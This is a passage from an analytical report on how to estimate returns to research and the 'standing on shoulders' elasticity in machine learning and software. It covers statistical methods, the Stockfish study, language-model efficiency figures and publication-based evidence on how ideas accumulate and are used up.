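Leaving out an input causes the same problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that existing estimates for AI come from years when computing power was growing rapidly alongside research effort. Some software improvements work best in large training runs, so these estimates may include gains that research could not have produced without more computing power. In that case, r would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

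### Regression on logarithms

When researchers have many readings of performance, they can estimate φ and λ with an ordinary linear regression:

log g ≈ log θ − (1 − φ) log A₁ + λ log R + error

Here g is the average proportional growth between two consecutive readings, A₁ is the performance level at the earlier reading, and R is the average effort between them. The regression finds the two slopes that fit best. The slope on log A₁ can be positive, so a regression, unlike the ratio of growth rates, can give a φ above one.

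The equation has three unknowns, so estimating them requires at least three intervals between readings, and more to allow for random variation. The readings also have to be close together. If effort changes a lot within an interval, average effort is a poor substitute for the average of R^λ, which the idea production function requires.

The method fails when performance stays the same or falls, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. American productivity was lower in 1983 than in 1976, so Erdil and colleagues didn't use a regression for it. Benchmark records can't fall, but they can go unbroken for months. Longer intervals would avoid most of the zeros but would blur the changes in effort.

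Measurement error can also bias the estimate, because A₁ appears on both sides of the equation. If a reading of A₁ is too high by chance, growth over the next interval looks too slow. High performance followed by slow growth looks like diminishing returns, so noise in the performance series can make the estimate of φ too low.

### Maximum likelihood

The third method builds luck into the idea production function. One version that Erdil and colleagues describe is:

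dA/A = θ A^(φ−1) R^λ dt + σ A^((φ−1)/2) R^(λ/2) dW

The first term on the right is the usual equation for proportional progress. The second adds random shocks, where dW is a draw from a normal distribution and σ sets the typical size of a shock. The exponents in the second term are half those in the first because shocks partly cancel out as they accumulate. A field that moves twice as fast goes through two years' worth of shocks in one year, but their combined size rises by a factor of √2 rather than two.

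For any choice of θ, φ, λ and σ, the equation gives the probability of the observed series. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values that maximize this probability. It can handle years in which performance fell, and Erdil and colleagues consider it the most accurate of the four methods when data are plentiful and the model is right.

The estimates of φ and λ depend on the assumed distribution of random shocks as well as on the average trend. If the model assumes normally distributed shocks, a very large jump is almost impossible, and the fit may distort φ and λ to make the jump less improbable. Erdil and colleagues found that both estimates also change substantially depending on whether researchers working at the same time are assumed to share the same shocks or have separate ones, a choice that theory doesn't settle. If the assumptions about shocks are wrong, more data may not bring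 the estimates closer to the true values.

### Bayesian estimation

Bayesian estimation uses the same kind of equation but starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what values seem plausible before seeing the data. It then updates the prior:

probability of the parameters given the data ∝ prior probability × probability of the data given the parameters

This works even with only one average growth rate, which is all Erdil and colleagues had for each of four fields of software. Their priors for λ and for 1 − φ each had a median of one and put 90 per cent of the probability between about 0.08 and 12.7. In computer vision, a single observation narrowed the 90 per cent range for r from 0.03–37.5 to 0.8–2.4, but λ could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 6.

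With so little data, the prior strongly affects the estimates. Erdil and colleagues allowed only positive values of 1 − φ, so they assumed that φ was below one before looking at any data. Like the ratio of growth rates, their estimates therefore can't test that assumption. They also chose the prior so that performance and effort would typically grow exponentially together. As a result, when progress is slower than the prior implies, the method tends to attribute the difference to diminishing returns.

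A single data point can't show whether the equation fits. Erdil and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian method to dividing growth rates, because both rely on the same equation but only the Bayesian method gives a range. That range assumes the equation is correct, so the true uncertainty is wider.

### The Stockfish study

The chess program Stockfish is the best-documented case in their survey. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains, and Erdil and colleagues converted these estimates into 255 readings of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, averaged over the previous 30 days. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent. The two series were much less closely correlated than those for the American economy, so the researchers could estimate φ and λ separately.

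The record is difficult to model in 2020, when the developers introduced NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. Efficiency jumped far more than is plausible under a normal distribution, so Erdil and colleagues used a distribution in which large upward jumps are rare but possible. Even so, few of the histories they simulated from the fitted model contained a jump like the real one.

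They report results from two of the four methods, with standard errors in brackets. The values of φ in the first row follow from φ = 1 − λ/r.

| Method | r | φ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of growth rates | 2.4 | 0.58 if λ is 1; 0.84 if λ is 0.39 | not estimated |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.52 (0.07) | 0.39 (0.08) |

According to the maximum likelihood estimate, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 per cent. Doubling efficiency raises absolute progress by about 44 per cent and lowers proportional progress by about 28 per cent. Past work on Stockfish therefore makes the next absolute gain easier and the next proportional gain harder. If the model is right, both conclusions are well outside the margin of error, because the estimated φ of 0.52 is about seven standard errors from both zero and one.

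The ratio of growth rates gives an r almost three times the maximum likelihood estimate, because Stockfish was growing at 55 per cent a year, far above the steady-state rate of about 19 per cent that the maximum likelihood estimates imply. If effort grew steadily, growth would take about three years to fall halfway from 55 to 19 per cent, and after eleven years, roughly the length of the record, it would still be about 25 per cent. Assuming that λ is one brings the ratio method's φ close to the maximum likelihood value, but only because r and λ are both too high and the errors offset each other.

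Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than those for other software because the Stockfish data are better. It also notes that the estimate doesn't rule out an r above 1, since 1 is only a little more than one standard error above it.

#### Comparison with a model without effort

Researchers can also check an effort series against a model in which λ is zero. Without giving a count, Erdil and colleagues write that effort measures often fail this check. In their survey, only the American economy and Stockfish have enough data to try it, and the American series fails.

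If effort had no effect on American productivity, an improvement in fit as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. They also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and λ was negative in six, which would mean that extra research slows progress. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all.

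Research may still have an effect despite this result. The best estimate of λ was above one, and the test would probably miss even a strong effect because the data amount to only about three independent observations. But anyone who uses the American data to estimate φ needs some other reason to believe that research matters.

Stockfish passes, as chance alone would produce such an improvement only about 0.4 per cent of the time. As a further check, Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the record and used them to predict the rest. The model with effort made the later data about 16 times as probable as the model without it, which they consider a slight advantage. They chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. Otherwise both fitted models would have treated large jumps as unlikely, and the comparison would have depended mainly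 on which one happened to give them a higher probability.

#### What could still be wrong

Even so, the Stockfish result may not be causal, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research effort. If a volunteer's computers broke down, for example, the number of tests would fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data but didn't find a convincing one. They warn that the bias could go in either direction.

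The conversion from Elo to efficiency uses the same constant for the whole period, which may also introduce error. If Elo points became harder to gain from faster hardware as Stockfish improved, later points would represent larger savings in computing power than the series records, and the true φ would be higher. The 2020 jump also reflects years of neural-network research that the Fishtest count leaves out. The model treats the jump as luck, which is reasonable for one event but would be misleading if chess programmers regularly benefited from work in other fields.

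### Separating φ from λ

A sudden change in effort can separate the two exponents because performance can't jump with it. Suppose that research effort doubles overnight in the field where r is 0.8 and performance grows by 8 per cent a year, then goes on growing as before. Proportional progress jumps to 16 per cent a year if λ is one and to 11.3 per cent if λ is 0.5. Performance eventually settles 74 per cent above its old path in both cases, so the useful data come from the first few years. However, new researchers need time to become productive, which could make λ look too low in those years. The change in effort must also have a cause unrelated to the field's prospects, such as an unexpected cut in funding.

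Comparing fields can also help. If two fields have reached the same performance level, but one has twice the research effort and progresses 41 per cent faster, λ is 0.5. This works only if both fields use comparable units and have the same θ, so that they would progress equally fast with equal effort. Letting θ differ between fields is more realistic, but the estimate then relies on changes within each field. If each field is growing steadily, those changes again determine only r.

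Another option is to take λ from outside the data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) follows Bloom and colleagues in using three quarters, because λ is hard to separate from diminishing returns to the performance level. With r at 0.8, this would put φ at 0.06, almost on the line between standing on shoulders and fishing out. But three quarters is an assumption about the whole economy, and nobody has shown that it applies to machine learning. Erdil and colleagues cite an analysis of many existing estimates that finds fairly strong crowding, which supports a λ below one but doesn't settle its value in a particular field.

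#### Proposed experiments

Experiments could measure λ directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying staff time as well. Random assignment avoids the bias that arises because promising projects attract more resources. If teams start from the same software and those given twice as much of every input progress 41 per cent faster, λ is 0.5 for those teams. Doubling only their computing power would measure only the effect of that input.

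Such an experiment wouldn't measure φ, because all the teams start at the same performance level. Researchers could still estimate φ by combining the experiment's λ with an r from historical data. If r is 0.8 and λ is between 0.4 and 0.6, φ is between 0.25 and 0.5. A direct test would give equally well-resourced teams older and newer versions of the same software, and keep those with the older version from copying improvements that are already public. That would be hard to arrange, since most researchers know about those improvements.

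An experiment on one team could also overestimate λ for the whole field. Giving a team more resources shows how much work is duplicated within that team, but not how often it repeats the work of other teams.

Ho and Whitfill propose two other kinds of experiment. One would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show whether researchers can make progress with cheap experiments. The other would separate gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms. They acknowledge that testing at the scale of the largest models is too expensive for most researchers, and that good experiments can't make up for a bad model of how research works.

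AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves, make some of these comparisons much cheaper. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel instead of one improved results on three of four tasks. The average best score rose by 21 per cent on one of those three, but the extra agents brought no gain on the fourth task, nanochat-autoresearch. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks but didn't stop progress from levelling off.

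*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a more favourable result for teams of two to 14 agents that organise their own work. The quality of each experiment was similar across most team sizes, which suggests little duplication. Running experiments on four graphics processors instead of one was 2.18 times as fast. This would give a λ of about 0.56 if it were the effect of four times the research effort, but the shortfall from a fourfold speedup came mainly from time agents spent reasoning between experiments, not from crowding.

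These studies suggest that λ depends on how researchers divide up the work, so it could change as laboratories hand more of that work to AI systems. They don't provide a value of λ for machine learning research, because a 21 per cent higher score isn't necessarily 21 per cent more progress, and copies of the same model may repeat one another's ideas more often than people with different training would.

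### Checks for a published estimate

- **Scale.** Find out what A measures. A φ for efficiency isn't comparable with one for error rates or an index.
- **Source of λ.** If the study assumed a value, recalculate φ = 1 − λ/r with others. A positive φ that turns negative when λ goes from 0.5 to one is weak evidence of a standing-on-shoulders effect.
- **Values the method allows.** A ratio of growth rates, or a prior that permits only positive values of 1 − φ, will always put φ below one.
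- **Effort against no effort.** The effort series should predict progress better than a model with λ at zero, preferably on data that the researchers held back.
- **Amount of information.** Multiply the number of observations by 1 − ρ². If the result is three or four, the data can't separate φ from λ.
- **Missing inputs.** Look for other things that grew at the same time, such as computing power or work in neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill think that adding academic research to their company data would slow the measured growth of effort and so raise r.
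- **Range of the data.** Chan and colleagues note that economists have mostly tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, so an estimate may not hold when research effort multiplies within a few years.

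## What the estimates for machine learning show

In a 2020 master's dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu asked whether research productivity is falling in machine learning as it has for chips and crops. He tracked progress on 93 benchmarks and measured research effort by counting the authors who published on each topic. He found a positive standing-on-shoulders effect, but crowding among researchers outweighed it, and research productivity fell by 4 to 26 per cent a year.

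According to Matt Clancy's summary in What's New Under the Sun, the author counts came from Web of Science, an index of academic journals, and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. In computer vision, which had 56 measures of progress, research effort rose about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress. Besiroglu found the same for language processing and for machine learning on graphs, which are networks of connected items.

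A field can have a positive φ and still lose research productivity every year. Dividing the equation for proportional progress by R and taking growth rates gives:

growth rate of research productivity = −(1 − φ) g_A − (1 − λ) g_R

The g_A term shows how much a higher performance level reduces productivity, and the g_R term shows how much crowding reduces it. Suppose performance and effort both grow by 20 per cent a year. If φ and λ are both 0.5, each term subtracts 10 percentage points, so productivity falls by 20 per cent a year. If φ is zero and λ is one, productivity falls just as fast, but entirely because of the higher performance level. Bloom and colleagues set λ at one and so attributed the whole fall to the performance level. Besiroglu allowed for crowding, which allows a higher estimate of φ.

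The range of annual declines from 4 to 26 per cent is weak evidence about φ, because when progress is steady, research productivity is inversely proportional to effort. The two ends of the range correspond to effort growth of about 4 and 35 per cent a year, so a steep fall may only mean that a topic attracted researchers quickly.

Most of the fall in productivity remained after Besiroglu corrected for benchmark ceilings, so the lack of room for improvement near 100 per cent can't be the main explanation. The author counts are a bigger concern, because they cover a whole field while each measure of progress covers one benchmark. If researchers move from an old benchmark to a newer one, productivity on the old one seems to fall even if ideas are no harder to find. But author counts also leave out computing power, which was growing fast, and including it would make the fall in productivity steeper.

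### Comparing papers from the same year

In their 2022 study of computer vision, the one that converted scores to odds, Besiroglu and colleagues compared papers from the same year instead of following a field over time. They estimated how much more progress a team makes when it has more computing power or more capable researchers. Their regressions cover 136 models from the decade to 2021, of which 96 classify images from the ImageNet collection and 40 detect objects in the MS COCO collection.

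They measured a paper's progress as its improvement in log-odds over the older models that papers of the time used for comparison, and computing power as the amount used in the final training run. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning publications to predict a paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. The network compressed the authors' track records into a single number, which served as the measure of the team's human capital. This number explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

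| Data | Models | Elasticity to computing power | Elasticity to human capital | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111–0.140 | 0.246–0.350 | 0.36–0.49 |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246–0.253 | 0.319–0.352 | 0.57–0.60 |
| Both, pooled | 136 | 0.145–0.176 | 0.278–0.298 | 0.42–0.47 |

The ranges come from versions of the regression with and without a time trend. On the pooled figures, doubling the computing power adds only 11 to 13 per cent to a paper's progress, and it would take roughly 50 to 120 times as much computing power to double that progress. The estimates changed little when the researchers dropped a few models at random or grouped papers into periods of six or 18 months. However, one of their robustness checks gives slightly lower pooled values, 0.132 and 0.245, for what appears to be the same one-year regression.

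The sum of the two elasticities is a rough estimate of λ. It is 0.42 to 0.47, close to the 0.39 for Stockfish, so doubling both inputs raises progress by 34 to 39 per cent. But this λ describes a single team. If ten teams publish the same improvement in the same year, every paper shows normal progress although the field has gained only once, so λ for the whole field could be lower. Human capital also has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and his co-authors acknowledge. Squaring their measure would have halved its elasticity and reduced the sum to about 0.3.

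#### Why the study gives no value of φ

For paper i in year t, the regression is:

log g_it = (φ − 1) log A_t + a log S_it + b log C_it + error

S is human capital, C is computing power, and a and b are their elasticities. The performance level A_t depends only on the year, because the model assumes that everyone can build on the methods published so far. The term (φ − 1) log A_t is therefore the same for every paper in a given year, and the researchers replaced it with a separate constant for each year, called a time effect.

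Time effects make the comparison between teams fairer, because a team in 2020 doesn't get credit for methods that were unavailable to a team in 2013. But each year's constant also absorbs everything else that changed that year, such as better programming tools or a shift in which older models papers used as baselines. The regression can't separate φ from these changes.

Comparing the yearly constants with the performance level, A, would give only weak evidence about φ. There are only about ten observations, and because performance rose throughout the period, any other steady trend would look like an effect of A. In the pooled version with a time trend, for example, the trend is slightly positive (0.032), so papers achieved a little more over time with the same inputs. If rising performance were the only cause, φ would be above one, but better tools could produce the same trend even if φ were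 well below one.

The study assumes a φ of one half, which the researchers describe as consistent with existing estimates. They needed a value to project how much the spread of deep learning (the use of large neural networks) could raise American productivity growth. In their model, growth is proportional to 1/(1 − φ − b). With b at 0.145, lowering φ from 0.5 to zero would cut projected growth by nearly 60 per cent, and raising it to 0.8 would multiply growth more than sixfold. Their projection that productivity growth could roughly double depends on the assumed φ, so it is not evidence about φ's true value.

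### Returns to research in four fields

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research, r, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of software, SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling, where the goal and the constraints are linear. The estimates are Bayesian, based on a single growth rate for each field, and use author counts to measure effort. The table gives φ, calculated from their estimates of 1 − φ, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. Author growth is efficiency growth divided by their simpler estimate of r, the ratio of efficiency growth to author growth.

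| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors per year | r | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 0.02 (−3.1 to 0.78) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | −0.02 (−2.9 to 0.79) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 0.35 (−1.9 to 0.86) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | −0.29 (−4.0 to 0.75) |

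The median r is above one in all four fields, so 1 per cent growth in the number of authors sustains more than 1 per cent growth in efficiency. R is about 0.25 to 0.32 for the American economy. Epoch AI writes that none of the four is significantly above one, but the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one.

That interval rests on weaker data than it suggests. Erdil and colleagues did not measure the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers directly, but inferred it by combining the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with another study's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The efficiency measures also differ between fields. According to Epoch AI, the vision figure refers to the computing power needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figure refers to how much experience a program needs before it performs well.

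The estimates of φ are far less informative than those of r. The prior put the median of φ at zero, and for computer vision and reinforcement learning the data barely changed it. Every interval includes values that imply a standing-on-shoulders effect and values that imply a fishing-out effect. The intervals all lie below one only because the prior excluded anything higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite this survey to support an elasticity below one for software, but only the Stockfish estimate supports that claim.

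For computer vision, borrowing the 2022 study's λ of 0.45 gives a more useful figure. With r at 1.44, φ is about 0.69. However, the estimate of λ accounts for computing power, while the estimate of r is based only on the number of authors. Epoch AI suspects that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, counting only authors makes r too high.

Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for milestone models doubled about every six months. If computing power in vision research grew at the same rate and is given a weight of 35 per cent, roughly its share of the summed elasticities, effort would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year instead of 1.9. In that case, r would be about 1.03 and φ about 0.56. These figures are rough, but φ is negative only if λ exceeds r, and duplication between teams would lower λ. A standing-on-shoulders effect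 therefore seems likely in computer vision, although its size is uncertain.

### Language models

The 2024 survey has no estimate for language models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used a rough value of one for r. Their efficiency figure is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It implies that efficiency tripled each year, so a given capability needed a third of the computing power it had needed a year earlier. They assumed that research effort also tripled each year, because research staff and computing power were both growing at roughly that rate.

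They cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3. With 2.5 for staff, weighted by their one-third share of costs, and the other two thirds of the weight on computing power, effort grows each year by:

g_R = ⅓ ln 2.5 + ⅔ ln 3.3 = 0.31 + 0.80 = 1.10

The growth rate of 1.10 is in natural logarithms and corresponds to a threefold increase. Growth this fast has to go into the formula as logarithms because the weighted average holds for continuous growth rates, not yearly percentages. Dividing the logarithm of each published efficiency gain by 1.10 gives r. The results come from simple arithmetic on other people's growth rates and assume a steady state.

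| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | r | φ if λ is 1 | φ if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small training runs | 0.37 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest training runs | 0.83 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

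With λ at 0.5, φ is positive in every row except the one for small training runs. With λ at 1, φ ranges from strongly negative to clearly positive. Every estimate of φ is below 1, as the method's assumption of steady growth requires.

Uncertainty about staff affects r much less than uncertainty about efficiency. In the middle row, r would be 1.07 if staff grew by a factor of two instead of 2.5, and 0.95 if it grew by a factor of three. The weights on staff and computing power also matter little, because the two inputs grew at similar rates. The vision study's elasticities imply that about 36 per cent of spending should go to computing power, and using that share instead of two thirds would raise r only to 1.08.

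The estimate for the growth of research computing is weaker. The factor of 3.3 covers all AI chips in the world, most of which may not be used for research. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If laboratories' research computing grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, r in the middle row would fall to 0.84.

If research instead depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, r changes greatly. Computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and the size of the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold, so the number of such experiments would fall by 27 per cent a year. Total effort would grow by only about 10 per cent a year, and r would be about 11. That value is hard to believe. More likely, laboratories' computing power has grown faster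 than the world's stock of chips, but nobody can check this without figures from the laboratories.

#### Why the efficiency estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Estimates for pretraining leave out later stages, in which developers train a model to follow instructions or to work through problems step by step. Estimates for all stages include those gains and tend to be higher. The size of the training run also matters. Gundlach and colleagues measured the table's figures of 1.5 for small runs and 2.5 for the largest.

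Scale doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-2 was small by today's standards, yet the cost of matching it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate is well above Gundlach and colleagues' figure for small runs.

Errors in estimates of training compute also cause errors in estimates of efficiency. If researchers think a model used half as much compute as it did, they will overestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by a factor of two. If this happens at the end of a two-year period and the figure for the start is correct, an apparent efficiency gain of ten times a year would really be about seven times a year. Such errors are most likely in recent estimates, because reliable compute figures are scarce for models released since 2024.

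Better training data may also account for much of the measured efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, from filtering out poor text to paying for specially written examples. Laboratories disclose little about their spending on data, and the calculation above omits that spending. If it grew faster than the other inputs, effort rose more than threefold a year and the estimates of r and φ are both too high.

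The efficiency figure should also cover the same work and the same period as the effort figure. A laboratory's headcount includes people who work on the later stages of training. If those teams grew fastest, headcount overstates the growth of effort in pretraining, and the values of r in the first three rows of the table are too low. The figure of ten times a year is newer than most of the staff data, and Cunningham and colleagues think effort is now growing much faster because laboratories have begun to spend heavily on running AI systems that write research code.

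By a rough calculation, if such systems averaged 5 per cent of research spending during the six months when their share of OpenAI's research compute grew 100-fold, they would have raised research effort by about 26 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent from staff and experiments. An estimate of r that leaves them out would be too high, although six months at one company is a poor guide to the whole industry.

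### Does faster progress since 2024 mean that φ is above one?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024 than before. If effort and training budgets had been constant, a lasting acceleration of this kind would mean that φ is above one, but both changed.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that larger training runs also raise the index, by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. They note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That gap is equivalent to about 12 times as much training compute. It could come entirely from a larger training run, or from one four times as large with algorithms three times as efficient. A faster rise in the index may therefore only mean that training budgets grew faster.

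Even if efficiency itself sped up, rising effort could be the reason. Rearranging the equation for the growth rate of g gives:

φ = 1 − (λ g_R − growth rate of g) / g_A

Suppose efficiency and effort both tripled each year on average, and the growth rate of efficiency doubled over two years. The growth rate of g is then 0.35 a year, and φ is about 0.3 if λ is one and about 0.8 if λ is 0.5. φ exceeds one only if λ is below about 0.3, because extra researchers and computing power then contribute too little to explain the acceleration.

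If g is rising, φ must be greater than 1 − λg_R/g_A. In this example, φ must be above zero if λ is one and above 0.5 if λ is 0.5. Acceleration would also make the values of r calculated from average growth rates too low. With λ at one, the true r in the example is about 1.5, but dividing the growth rates gives 1.0. A confirmed acceleration in efficiency would therefore strengthen the case for a standing-on-shoulders effect, but it would not show that progress could keep accelerating if effort stayed constant.

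The pattern over time could help distinguish the explanations. If φ were above one, proportional progress would keep speeding up even after research effort levelled off. A single change of pace followed by steady growth would fit better with a new method that raised θ, such as training models to reason at length, or with a change in how fast budgets were growing. OpenAI's surge in spending on coding systems came too late to explain a change that began in 2024.

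To find out whether g has risen, researchers would have to subtract the growth of training compute from the rise in the index. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the compute used for models released since 2024, the period in question.

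## Evidence from papers, ideas and researchers' attention

An estimate of φ shows the net effect of past progress but not what causes it. The cause matters for forecasting. If φ is high because a field borrows methods from neighbouring fields, for example, φ could fall once there is little left to borrow. Most of the evidence on causes comes from publication records, which cover far more research than benchmarks do but don't measure how good the results are.

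### How earlier work helps

Some methods are useful far beyond the problems researchers devised them to solve. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked the topics of 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. In 2022, fewer than 340 papers, or under 4 per cent, had "language model" in their keywords. By 2025, 3,720 did, nearly a fifth of the total. The approach also spread to computer vision. CVPR, a vision conference, had no papers on large language models before 2020, but the topic ranks among its ten most common for the whole period.

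These counts show how fast a method can spread, but not how much it helped. Some researchers may have switched because the topic was fashionable or easy to fund.

Shared code saves work more directly. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the example of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A developer who needs to solve a system of linear equations can call a NumPy function, which uses routines from another library, LAPACK. The developer doesn't have to write the procedure, though the computer still has to do the calculation.

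Some advances leave little that others can reuse. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Sunehag argues that such a proof improves human understanding only if it gives readers ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. A paper posted the day after the proof was reported did use the result to prove another. In machine learning, a laboratory may give other researchers little to build on if it raises its score with a larger training run or keeps its method secret.

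Researchers can also combine existing ideas, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. A field with 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs, and one with 200 has 19,900. If A is the number of ideas and progress depended only on the number of pairs, φ would be about 2. But researchers have to test the pairs, and if a fixed number of researchers test a fixed number of pairs each year and the same share succeed, the field gains the same number of ideas every year and φ is zero. φ is above zero only if past work helps researchers choose better pairs or test them faster.

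### What makes the next advance harder

The simplest obstacle is the fishing-out effect. Sunehag describes an S-shaped pattern in which a new method develops slowly, then brings rapid progress, and finally yields smaller gains as researchers use up its opportunities. Erdil and Sevilla found shrinking improvements on benchmarks, which fits the last stage.

Better tools could make up for harder problems, though. Nintil, a science and technology blog, notes that the CERN particle physics laboratory is more complex than Marie Curie's, but its builders had computers and better materials. The blog finds no good explanation for why difficulty should grow faster than the tools improve.

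Another obstacle is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Older data on AI are consistent with this. In 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, the average number of authors per paper rose between the early 1980s and 2023, as did the average number of references. Both rose faster in 1,422 prominent arXiv papers from the last decade or so of that period. If each researcher masters a smaller part of the field, a project needs more people and has more earlier work to cite.

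Other explanations fit these trends about as well. Universities may expect students to publish more papers, which encourages students to share the work, and journals may have become stricter about citing earlier research. A rise in the age at which researchers publish their first important paper would be more direct evidence, but these data don't include that age. The trends are therefore weak evidence that the burden has grown, and they don't show how much it slows progress.

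*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adds that the division of science into disciplines makes ideas harder to combine. This may affect machine learning less than most sciences, because its subfields increasingly use the same methods.

### Less work than starting over, more than last time

It may seem contradictory to say that earlier results help researchers and that progress is getting harder. Sunehag separates the two claims by making two comparisons. The first is between the work an advance takes with the results of earlier stages and the work it would take without them. The second is between the work this advance takes and the work the previous one took. In his framework:

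work needed = work from the original starting point − work saved by inherited results

The next advance takes less work than the last only if the saving grows by more than the work from the original starting point.

In one of his examples, a computer determines whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. For a string of 100 digits, this takes 101 operations from scratch, but only two if the computer has stored the answer for the first 99 digits and its place in the string. The saving grows as the string gets longer, but each new digit still takes two operations, so the next step gets neither easier nor harder.

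In research, the work per advance could rise despite large savings, as in these made-up figures.

| Advance | Work from the original starting point | Work saved | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Second | 250 | 130 | 120 |
| Third | 500 | 320 | 180 |

Inherited results save 20 per cent of the work on the first advance and 64 per cent on the third, but each advance still takes 50 per cent more work than the one before. The elasticity φ depends only on the last column. If each advance doubles performance and λ is one, the work per doubling rises by a factor of 2^(1−φ). A factor of 1.5, as here, gives a φ of about 0.4. If the work tripled each time, φ would be about −0.6, even if researchers could make no progress without earlier results. A negative φ therefore doesn't mean that past work is useless.

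Sunehag's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure progress in machine learning. He relies on Bloom and colleagues for evidence that advances take more and more work. Measuring how much work existing libraries and published methods save would require asking comparable teams to reach the same target with and without them.

### Do breakthroughs use up the ideas around them?

Past success may also hold a field back by drawing researchers to the same approach. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum but narrow the search for alternatives. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for this effect in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

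The idea production function includes only the amount of effort researchers supply. Lu and colleagues argue that the variety of researchers' work matters too, because the next breakthrough may have to combine ideas that the current approach hasn't absorbed. They compare the loss of such ideas to what happened in Tasmania, where people lost skills such as fishing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia and left too few people to pass the skills on. AI has plenty of researchers, but if they all work on one approach, other ideas could still fade.

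To measure attention, Lu and colleagues picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year. They then calculated the Gini coefficient of these counts, which is zero if all keywords are equally common and close to one if a few dominate. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and rose to 0.33 over the next eight years. This means the average gap between the counts of two randomly chosen keywords grew from 52 to 66 per cent of the average count. They also found a rise using five or 15 keywords per paper. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent.

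They also tracked individual ideas by treating each noun as one idea. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is new in the first year it is stable and dead after three consecutive years in which it is not, although it can become active again. The active stock is every noun that has ever been stable, minus the dead ones.

New nouns became more common after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era of deep learning, and again after the transformer. Each rise was followed by a decline. The active stock also grew to a higher level after each breakthrough but then fell below the curve that Lu and colleagues had fitted to its growth, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The stock also seemed to be starting to decline since 2022, when large language models became popular.

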